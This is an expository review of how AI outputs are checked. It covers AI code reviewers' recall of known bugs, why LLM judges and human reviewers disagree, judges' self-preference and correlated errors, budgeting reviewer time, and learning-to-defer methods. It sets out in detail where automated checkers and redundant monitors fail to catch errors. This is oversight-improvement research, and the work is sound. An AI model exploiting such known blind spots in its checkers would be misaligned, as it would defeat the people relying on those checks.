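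- Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had agents search whole repositories for bugs, with no pull request to narrow the search. They then checked which of 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months the agents had found.

| Study | Known defects | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* | Planted in small programs | About 99% |
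| Yang, He and colleagues | Caught by people before merging | 79.6% (best model) |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Found after merging | 64.2% (best model) |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | Security flaws in large programs | 32.5% to 78.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | Patches that passed weak tests | 55% (best setting) |
| Pereira and colleagues | SWE-bench bugs | About 33% (best systems) |
| Paina and colleagues | Anywhere in a repository, fixed later | 20.8% (best run) |

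The studies used different models and scoring rules, so the table doesn't reliably rank difficulty. The labels are also uncertain. In the study by Shen and colleagues, a model flagged 32 of the 55 supposedly wrong patches as cases where the bug report might not require what the failing test checked, so some of the AI reviewer's apparent misses may have been correct decisions.

A finding can also be correct without matching a known defect. In the tests by Paina and colleagues, at most 8.1% of an agent's findings matched a bug that maintainers later fixed, but when a panel of models examined a sample of the unmatched findings, it confirmed 84% as real bugs. The agents tended to report local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input. Someone who reads only the agents' findings would conclude that they are usually right,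 but wouldn't learn that the agents miss most of the bugs maintainers later fix. Similarly, Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's AI reviewer, were useful, although it caught only 8.1% of the known defects.

Recall also depends on whether the code is private or open source. When Yang, He and colleagues tried the same approach on 800 bugs from two very large private repositories, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Private projects may also require knowledge that wasn't in the models' training data.

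These numbers go out of date quickly. On the open-source bugs, the best recall rose from 47.7% with a model released in February 2026 to 71.9% with one released in July.

### Why AI reviewers miss defects

An AI reviewer usually opens the right file but often misses the bug in it. Across the leading models that Yang, He and colleagues tested, 95.6% of runs opened the file that contained the bug and 80.2% commented on that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug.

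Yang, Yang and colleagues found the same with security flaws. In 68% of misses, the model reported a problem in the file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One small change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory the program had already freed. All eight models commented on the file, but four reported that the program failed to free the memory, and the three GPT models reported a logic error. A wrong diagnosis might still lead an expert to the flaw, but it could also lead someone to fix the wrong thing.

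Automated checkers make some mistakes because they trust what the author wrote. In one case from Yang, He and colleagues, the pull request's description and a code comment both described behavior the code didn't have, but every model endorsed the code. Running the code can expose such a mismatch, yet the agents ran something in only about 8% of their steps.

Remembering a bug's official fix may also mislead AI reviewers. Shen and colleagues used old bugs whose fixes may have been in the training data. When Opus 5.5 appeared to rely on remembering the fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. The patches in those cases may have been harder to judge, so the difference doesn't prove that memory caused the errors.

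### Does more computing raise recall?

Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review the same 90 patches at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers.

| Effort | Average cost per review | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Sound patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.044 | 37 | 2 |
| Medium | $0.095 | 26 | 2 |
| High | $0.120 | 25 | 2 |

Raising the reviewing model's effort from low to medium caught 11 more wrong patches, at about 41 cents each. Raising it from medium to high caught one more, for $2.30. At low effort, the model sometimes produced no reasoning before answering. It accepted all 18 patches it reviewed this way, and six of them were wrong.

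If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, having Opus review them at medium effort cuts the share of wrong patches among those accepted from about 17% to 9%. High effort cuts it only to 8.8%. This levelling off is consistent with Bartolucci and Vivo's model of review, in which some errors remain however long the checker looks. But Shen and colleagues didn't test Opus's highest effort settings, and two smaller models gained more between medium and high effort than Opus did.

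Other tests found gains over a wider range, but at a much higher cost. Yang, He and colleagues increased the effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from low to maximum, which raised its recall from about 36% to 57% at 23 times the cost. When Paina and colleagues raised the same model's effort, recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the cost of searching all 20 repositories rose from $8 to $131. Precision stayed near 7%, so the extra computing produced more findings, but about the same share of them were correct.

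A team can use a curve like this to decide how much checking to do. The publisher O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's developers plot how many bugs their system catches against the number of agents they assign, then use the curve to choose how many to assign.

The number of flaws a model finds depends on how the computing is used as well as how much is used. Yang, He and colleagues asked models to list more findings and rank them by severity. This raised the recall of several models by about five percentage points at little or no extra cost, but had almost no effect on Opus 5, which already reported more. When Yang, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside a specialised security tool, the model found fewer flaws at about five times the cost, mostly because it more often reported nothing. A different security tool raised the recall of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the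 cost.

Adding more models has limits too. All eight models in the security study missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If they had missed flaws independently, all eight would have missed only about one flaw in 5,000, based on their individual recall.

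## Why do human reviewers and automated checkers disagree?

Researchers usually test an automated checker by comparing its verdicts with a person's, and they tend to count disagreements as the checker's errors. But the person may have missed something, seen different evidence or applied a different standard, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of outputs on which two checkers give the same verdict. When defects are rare, raw agreement can be high even if the automated checker is nearly useless.

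| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checker rejects | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Automated checker accepts | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The human reviewer and the automated checker agreed on 90 of 100 outputs, but the checker caught only one of the six that the reviewer rejected. A program that accepted everything would have agreed with the reviewer on 94.

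*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each side made the same number of rejections but chose them at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In the example, both would accept an output by chance 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both would reject it 0.36% of the time. So $p_e$ is 0.8872, and kappa is 0.0128/0.1128, or 0.11. If each had rejected half the outputs and they had still agreed on 90, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

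Kappa also changes with the base rate. An automated checker with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, compared with a reviewer who is always right, has a kappa of 0.40 if 2% of the outputs are defective and 0.85 if half of them are. Kappas from studies with different defect rates are therefore hard to compare, and the full table of counts is more informative than either measure.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, report a real case of high agreement with a low kappa. They had AI agents solve maths word problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. A simple program, the detector, then read the record of each run and reported whether the agent had re-checked a calculation. One of the researchers also reviewed the records and agreed with the detector in 67 of 81 cases (83%), but kappa was only 0.29. The reviewer found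 a genuine re-check in just six cases, while the detector reported 16, including four of those six. A detector that never reported a re-check would have agreed with the reviewer in 75 cases.

Even the 83% is probably too high, because the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for about three quarters of the records, confirmed all of them in one step. Adeniji and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge 40 randomly chosen records without seeing the labels. The annotators' kappas with the detector were 0.28 and −0.18, where a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

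### How often do people agree with each other?

The same two annotators agreed on all 40 records about whether the agent's final answer was correct, but on only 30 about whether the agent had genuinely checked its work (kappa 0.29). The detector's low score therefore can't be attributed entirely to the detector, because people who read the same record can't reliably say what it should have reported.

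Human reviewers disagree with each other, so a checker's agreement with a human label is an imperfect measure of its accuracy. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of outputs. A perfect checker would agree with each of them on only 90%. A checker that matches one reviewer 82% of the time may therefore be as accurate as the other reviewer, though it could still improve.

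Human reviewers agree only moderately with each other when they judge AI agents that use websites. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two annotators judge each of 106 runs. The annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, and between 0.36 and 0.45 on how well it had carried out the task, allowing for obstacles outside its control such as a login page.

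Rosset and colleagues also built an LLM judge, the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then picks out the screenshots relevant to each criterion. Its kappa with the human labels for goal achievement was 0.58, so they conclude that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That conclusion is probably too generous, because the labels combine several people's judgments and so contain fewer individual errors. The Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.39 with the judgments the annotators made before seeing its reasoning.

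The researchers then used the Universal Verifier to re-mark agents' runs on three benchmarks. The benchmarks' own checkers had accepted between 23% and 72% of the runs that the Universal Verifier marked as failures. On WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, the success rate of a small agent called Fara-7B was 74.6% under the original checker and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier.

Part of that gap comes from the Universal Verifier's strictness. In two sets of human-labeled runs, it accepted 1% and 8% of the failures, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successes. If the same error rates hold on WebVoyager, correcting for them gives Fara-7B a success rate of roughly 50%. The original checker was still much too lenient. In the same two sets, it accepted 45% and 60% of the runs that people had judged to be failures.

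### Where the disagreements come from

Human reviewers and automated checkers often disagree because they have seen different evidence. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that span simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. LLM judges check the agent's changes to the services' databases, its final message to the user, and whether it followed instructions. In an audit of 200 runs, human reviewers agreed with the judges on 97.5% of the database checks, 92% of the final messages and all of the instruction checks.

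The judges wrongly rejected two final messages. In both cases the agent had given the correct answer earlier in the conversation, but the judge read only the final message. The judges also accepted faulty outputs, including claims they couldn't test because they had no record of what the agent had done. Taking the majority of three votes from the same judge did not raise agreement, which is unsurprising if all three votes were based on the same incomplete evidence.

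Sometimes the evidence isn't in the record. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, point out that screenshots may not show whether an agent changed a file or left a program running in the background, and that people struggle with such cases too. Their checker can run commands on the computer to find out. On a set of desktop tasks, the agent needed an average of 28.5 steps to do the task, and the checker needed 17.4 to verify it.

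Two checkers with the same evidence may still apply different standards. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table through Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable instead. Rosset and colleagues give priority to the user's main purpose, so they would usually accept this, but a stricter reviewer would not. When Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark had labelled successful, they rejected eight. The annotators may have mislabelled some of the eight, but other disagreements may only reflect different guidelines.

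Written guidelines can help human reviewers and automated checkers apply similar standards, but they can't resolve ambiguity in the task itself. Rosset and colleagues give the example of asking an agent where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place. The machine learning conference has a second venue in Mexico City, and whether an answer that leaves it out is good enough depends on what the user wanted to know, which only the user can say.

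Other disagreements are plain errors by the checker. In *MultiVerse*, a line of test code rejected a message postponing a software release because the message contained the words "deploy tonight". Rosset and colleagues found that LLM judges often add requirements that the task never mentioned. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, 12 of the detector's 14 disagreements with the reviewer arose because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. Changing that rule would help more than reviewing the 12 cases separately.

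People make plain errors too. After Rosset and colleagues' annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether the agent had succeeded. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the verifier flagged a problem they had overlooked. Agreement between the verifier and the annotators rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. Some of that rise may be deference, since a confident explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

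The same doubt applies to the *MultiVerse* audit, in which reviewers saw a judge's verdict and explanation before giving their own. They found no errors in 100 instruction checks. A separate review of 180 decisions, in which the judge's verdicts were initially hidden, overturned 11 of the 90 rejections and none of the 90 acceptances. The second review covered every type of instruction equally, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that auditors find more errors if they have to reach their own verdict before seeing the judge's.

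### Do LLM judges favour their own answers?

The errors described so far might go in either direction, but LLM judges also have a consistent bias towards their own output, known as *self-preference*. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using a different model as the judge is only a partial remedy. They had nine judges mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model, using a statistic related to kappa that measures how often two models choose the same answer beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers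 controlled for the models' accuracy.

In one example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of the answers from a larger model in Meta's Llama family. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could check against known answers. It scored 51%, and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

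*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way this can happen, which doesn't require a judge to recognise or favour a related model's style. A judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer, and marks a right answer wrong if it would have got the question wrong. Judges therefore overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrate stronger ones.

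Kim and colleagues found that, on one leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models.

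The 33% baseline makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent answers would overlap more than the baseline assumes. The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The overlap limits what a vote can achieve, whatever its cause. On the Colombian questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

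### Why a second checker adds less than it seems to

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

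$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

For Kohli's nine judges, this comes to 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.6 votes. Human annotators were much more independent, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same accuracy when they all agree.

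Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which the annotators disagreed, so nine models could all give the same reasonable answer that most people did not choose. But Kohli estimates that differences in how much people disagreed about each item explain only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset.

The effect on missed defects follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two checkers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the defects, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

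$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the chance that both checkers would miss an error if they were independent, and the second is the extra chance due to their correlation. The table uses a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's average.

| Share of defects each checker misses | Share both miss if errors are independent | Share both miss at a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
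| 20% | 4% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 1% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.8% |

When two checkers each miss 20% of defects, adding the second cuts escaped errors roughly in half, rather than to a fifth as it would if their misses were independent. Assuming independence becomes more misleading as checkers improve. At a miss rate of 2%, it understates the number of shared misses by a factor of about 20.

The number of shared misses can fall even as more capable models make more similar mistakes, the trend that worries Goel and colleagues. If two checkers each miss 20% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of defects get past both. If each misses only 10% but the correlation rises to 0.5, 5.5% get past both.

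Choosing the second checker from a different company is less useful than it sounds, because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 15 open-weight models, which judged whether simple claims were true. They read each model's verdict with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

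If those correlations hold and the first checker misses 20% of defects, adding a second checker from another family that also misses 20% leaves 8.2% of defects undetected. Adding one from the same family that misses 15% leaves almost exactly as many. A team choosing between these two second checkers needs to know the recall of each on the team's own work.

### What can disagreement reveal?

Disagreements between checkers are a good guide to where people should look for errors. Yang, Gun and colleagues used them to find faults in their own benchmark. Across 19,850 runs, their test code rejected 561 that the LLM judge had accepted, and accepted 998 that the judge had rejected. An AI review of a sample suggested that the test code was wrong in about 415 of the 561 cases, and the judge in about half of the 998. Treating either checker as the standard would have hidden hundreds of mistakes. The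 researchers rewrote the faulty tests.

Agreement is a weaker signal. Suppose two checkers judge 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are defective. Each catches 80% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

| Verdicts | Defective | Sound | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 704 | 194 | 78% |
| One rejects, one accepts | 192 | 513 | 27% |
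| Both accept | 104 | 8,293 | 1.2% |

A reviewer who reads the 705 outputs on which the checkers disagree will find a defect in more than one in four, compared with one in ten for outputs chosen at random. But if a cascade escalates only disagreements, no reviewer will see the 104 defects that both checkers accepted. The number of disagreements also doesn't show how many defects both checkers missed. If two checkers started making exactly the same mistakes, their disagreements would disappear and the team would have less reason to suspect a problem.

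In the probe experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between the two checkers exposed only about 40% of the better checker's errors on false claims. Both checkers made the other 60%.

A closer review can resolve a disagreement if one checker lacked evidence or made a mistake. If the task is ambiguous, another review only adds one more opinion, and somebody has to decide what the task means.

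Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two checkers a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The test can't catch models that are consistently wrong, such as two that both accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller.

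## How should a fixed checking budget be divided?

An output on which two checkers disagree is more likely than most to be defective, but reviewing it may still be a poor use of a reviewer's time, depending on how much harm a defect would do, whether a review would find it, and how long the review would take.

### Loss averted per minute

Suppose output $i$ is defective with probability $p_i$, and a defect that escapes causes a loss of $K_i$. A check takes $c_i$ minutes and finds the defect, if there is one, with probability $d_i$. Checking the output then averts a loss of $p_i d_i K_i$ on average, which for each minute of checking comes to

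$$\frac{p_i\, d_i\, K_i}{c_i}.$$

A reviewer with a fixed budget can prevent the most loss by starting with the output that has the highest value per minute and working down the list until time runs out. Under any other plan, the reviewer could prevent more loss by moving some minutes from a lower-value check to a higher-value one.

The value per minute at the point where time runs out is the price of reviewer time, because it is roughly what one more minute would be worth. If that price is $\theta$, an output is worth checking when

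$$p_i > \frac{\theta\, c_i}{d_i K_i}.$$

For a very short check, $d_i/c_i$ is the rate $\kappa$ at which review finds errors, and this becomes Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold, $\theta/(\kappa K)$.

A reviewer might have 40 minutes to check three outputs: A, a routine script; B, a change to a payment system; and C, a long summary of documents the reviewer has no time to read.

| Output | Chance of a defect ($p$) | Loss if it escapes ($K$) | Chance the check finds it ($d$) | Minutes ($c$) | Loss averted ($pdK$) | Loss averted per minute |
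|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.02 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.50 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The reviewer should check A and B, which averts a loss of 0.87. A reviewer who considered only the chance of a defect would check C and then A, which averts only 0.37 and leaves ten minutes, too few to check B. C is the output most likely to be wrong, but checking it is nearly useless because the reviewer would miss nine defects in ten.

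Ranking by stakes and time while ignoring detection gives the same bad result. The expected loss per minute of checking, $pK/c$, is 0.05 for C, 0.033 for B and 0.03 for A, so the reviewer would again start with C and have too little time left for B.

The loss averted by an extra minute of checking also shows whether the budget is the right size. If one unit of loss is $1,000, checking B averts $20 a minute and checking C would avert $5. A reviewer paid $100 an hour costs about $1.67 a minute, so even C would be worth checking, and the firm should buy more review time.

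Most of the 0.87 comes from B, whose numbers are the hardest to estimate. By the rule of three, it takes about 150 checks of similar work that find no errors to show that an error rate is below 2%.

### Checks that can't be split

The argument for working down the list depends on the reviewer being able to stop partway through a check and keep a proportionate share of the benefit. If each check is all or nothing, following the list can avert less than another choice would. With 30 minutes instead of 40, the reviewer would check A, find that B no longer fits, and check C, averting 0.37, whereas checking B alone would avert 0.60.

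Finding the best set of indivisible checks is an example of the *knapsack problem*, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. Working down the list may not find the best set, but the total value falls short of the best possible by at most the value of the first check that didn't fit. With hundreds of short checks, the shortfall is a small part of the total.

Many checks can be split into parts, and the first part is often the most productive. In Lijo's test of an AI reviewer on company briefs, looking up one of a brief's nine figures caught 32% of the planted defects, looking up three caught 48%, and looking up all nine caught every defect. Looking up one figure at random would have caught about 11%, so the reviewer evidently started with the more suspicious figures.

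When 5% of the briefs were defective, a full check took 27 minutes, and releasing a brief unchecked led to an expected loss of 30 minutes. A single three-minute lookup would have missed 68% of defective briefs, bringing the expected total to $3 + 0.68 \times 30$, or about 23 minutes, which is better than either extreme. Yet the AI reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and at this error rate it checked every line in 54% of its reviews. Lijo notes that neglecting partial checks did little harm in this task. The advantage of a single lookup is also uncertain, because the detection rates come from only 25 defective briefs at each number of lookups.

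### When a check can't change the decision

So far, every unchecked output has been released. But someone who thinks C has a 50% chance of being defective could also withhold it without checking. Releasing it carries an expected loss of 1.0. If the loss from withholding a sound version would be less than 2, withholding C unchecked is better than releasing it.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) start *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* from the principle that a review is worth something only if it could change what happens next. Suppose an output has a 60% chance of being defective, and a review has a 40% chance of lowering that estimate to 30% and a 60% chance of raising it to 80%. If releasing a defective output is as bad as withholding a sound one, and each counts as a loss of 1, the owner should withhold anything more than 50% likely to be defective. Without a review, the owner would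 withhold this output, for an expected loss of 0.40. With a review, the owner would release it if the estimate fell to 30%, which cuts the expected loss to 0.24.

If releasing a defective output does five times as much harm as withholding a good one, the owner should withhold any output with more than a one-in-six chance of being defective. The chance is above that whether the review puts it at 30% or 80%, so the owner will withhold the output either way. The review is therefore worthless, even though the reviewer knows just as much as before.

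Shah and colleagues tested this with an AI model and five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. When both kinds of error were treated as equally bad, the readings that most improved the model's predictions also tended to be the most valuable for the decision in all 25 pairs. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed case, the readings had any estimated value for the decision in only seven pairs. Even among the images on which radiologist and model disagreed most, an average of 97.4% of readings had no estimated value for the decision. A review may therefore not be worth doing even when the reviewer and the model strongly disagree.

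They also ranked images by how much a radiologist's reading was expected to improve the decision, using only information available before the reading. When readings could often change the decision, this ranking made better use of a limited review budget than ranking by the model's uncertainty or by how much the radiologist was likely to add to the prediction. When readings could seldom change the decision, this ranking did about as well as choosing the images closest to the decision threshold.

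The value of finding a defect also depends on whether the reviewer can correct it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a rule much like $pdK/c$, with ease of correction in place of the chance of detection. They tested it on 720 answers to questions about company finances and scientific claims, half of which they had made wrong on purpose, with enough review for 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by their rule both selected close to the maximum possible number of wrong answers. But the risk ranking selected about 43 errors whose correction followed directly from the evidence, while their rule selected about 102.

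Some of this advantage follows from the design, because the researchers set how easy each type of error was to correct, and the type also largely determined whether a correction counted. No people took part, and every review used the same share of the budget. The test gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer. If reviewers could have withheld wrong answers, both rankings would have stopped about the same number of errors, but the risk ranking would have stopped more of the serious ones, which tended to be hard to correct.

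### From the reject option to learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers usually study a version of this problem called *deferral*, in which a model either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest approach to a 1970 paper by Chow. In this approach, a classifier has a *reject option*, which means it can decline to decide when it is too unsure. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%. This is the allocation rule for cases that differ only in $p$.

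Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that the reject option ignores the person's accuracy. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the person has a 60% chance, deferring to the person makes an error more likely, even if the model is unsure. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the model and the deferral rule together and counts the person's mistakes as well as the model's.

The same comparison fills a gap in the allocation rule, which ignores the harm a reviewer can do to sound work. Suppose a model is wrong with probability $p$. A reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability $d$ and spoils a right one with probability $f$. Review then changes the chance of a right decision by

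$$p\,d - (1-p)\,f.$$

With $p = 0.05$, $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.04$, the net gain from review is $0.030 - 0.038 = -0.008$, so review makes the results slightly worse. As a model improves, the same reviewer fixes fewer errors and overturns more correct decisions.

Consulting a person also costs money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a consultation fee to the expected error loss of each option. The best rule chooses the option with the lowest total for each case.

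Training a model to follow that rule is hard because the number of wrong decisions changes in jumps, so standard training methods can't minimize it directly. Researchers instead train on a smoother substitute called a *surrogate loss*. A bad surrogate can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that the surrogate Madras and colleagues used had this flaw, and proposed one without it.

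An example from Montreuil and colleagues shows how this can happen. The first of two experts has an expected cost of 0.10 when working alone and 0.90 when given some expensive extra information. The second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert, working alone. But one natural-looking surrogate in effect scores each expert by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the costs without and with the information. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40. Training favours the lower score, so it picks the second expert because of an option that nobody would use.

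Training the model and the deferral rule together can make the model specialise in the cases it keeps, because the training ignores its mistakes on cases that go to people. Alves and colleagues point out that when people are unavailable, the model has to decide the cases it is worst at. They recommend training the model and the rule separately.

### Experts with limited time

If one expert is better than the model and every other expert on every case, ordinary learning to defer sends that expert all the cases. Alves and colleagues therefore limit how many cases each expert gets in each batch, such as a day's alerts. They use batches because balancing the work over a month could still give an expert more cases in one day than they can review.

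With these limits, assigning each case in turn to the best available expert no longer gives the best overall result. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one of two cases.

| | Chance that Ana is right | Chance that Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

A system that assigns cases one at a time gives case 1 to Ana, who is slightly better at it than Ben, and then has to give case 2 to Ben, who is weak at it. The expected number of right decisions is 1.55. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana raises it to 1.80, because Ana's advantage over Ben is larger on case 2.

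Alves and colleagues estimate how likely each expert is to be right on each case, then have an optimisation program assign the whole batch at once. They tested this on simulated applications for bank accounts, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided them among nine simulated analysts and a second model. The results below are from one of the six scenarios, which had fewer alerts and intermediate costs.

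| How the system assigned the alerts | Cost of errors per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| All to the model | 4.58 |
| At random among the analysts and the model | 4.0 |
| One at a time, to the best expert with room left | 3.63 |
| As a whole batch | 3.4 |

Across the six scenarios, assigning whole batches cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, and it did significantly better than assigning case by case in five of them. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. The estimates of which analysts would be right had ranked cases worse than chance there, and no assignment method can make good use of such estimates. Real analysts may also be harder to predict than the simulated ones, whose mistakes followed a formula based on the details of each application.

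Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to staff. The strongest analyst may get the hardest cases, make more mistakes as a result, and look worse than colleagues in a performance review. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare the analysts fairly.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as changing with the amount of work already done, whereas a fixed limit assumes it stays the same from the first case to the last. If accuracy falls over the day, an extra check takes up time and also lowers $d$ in the allocation rule for every check that follows.

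Most methods for assigning work under capacity limits learn their assignment rule in advance from a fixed dataset. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns how good each person or model is during the work itself, while keeping each one's workload within a long-run limit.

### When escalated cases join a queue

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an escalated case may have to join a queue and delay the cases behind it. A language model answers a stream of questions, each with some level of confidence. For each question, the system either sends out the model's answer or defers to a team of experts, who are assumed to be always right. It should defer when the expected cost of an error is greater than the experts' fee plus the waiting costs that one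 more case would add to the queue.

In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a consultation costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. A case that joins $b$ others therefore takes an average of $(b+1)/0.35$ rounds to clear, and the first round is free. If no more questions were coming, deferring would cost

$$0.25 + 0.03\left(\frac{b+1}{0.35} - 1\right).$$

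| Cases already waiting | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 7 | 91% |

If more cases are on the way, these thresholds are higher still, because later cases may have to wait behind this one. A team that always escalates at the same level of risk will therefore escalate too many cases when the queue is long and too few when it is empty. In the simulations, policies that ignored the queue generally did much worse when cases could pile up, but no worse when the experts cleared every case before the next one arrived.

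The system must also estimate how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It can learn this only from questions it has deferred, after an expert has reviewed them. If the model is right half the time at some level, there is a one-in-four chance that the first two reviews at that level both find it right. A system that relied on those two reviews alone would stop deferring those questions, and so would get no further reviews to correct its estimate.

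Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. The system therefore defers more at first, unless the queue is too long. They compare its total loss with that of the best policy for someone who already knew the true accuracies. In the worst case, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions would about double the total gap and halve the gap per question.

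They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, with simulated queues. Small open-weight models answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence level. On the medical questions, two of these models were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. On those questions, a policy that treated agreement as the true chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best learning method. On the mathematics questions, where agreement predicted accuracy better, that policy did about as well as the researchers' main method over 100,000 questions.

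### The cost of learning a deferral rule

Training a deferral rule can use up expert time. To learn which expert suits which case, the standard method requires every expert to judge every training example, so nine analysts and 10,000 examples would mean 90,000 judgments.

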